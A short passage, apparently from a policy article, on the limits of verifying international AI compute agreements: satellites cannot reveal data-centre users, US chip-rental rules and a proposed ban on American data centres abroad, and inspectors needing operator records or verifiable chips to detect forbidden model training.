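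However, satellites cannot show who is using a data centre. The American rules of 16 November partly target Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. Such a ban would make each country's computing power easier to count, but it would rule out Plan A's proposal to put American data centres within China's reach. Inspectors would still need operators' customer records, or chips that can prove what they have computed, to find out whether a visible data centre was training a forbidden model.
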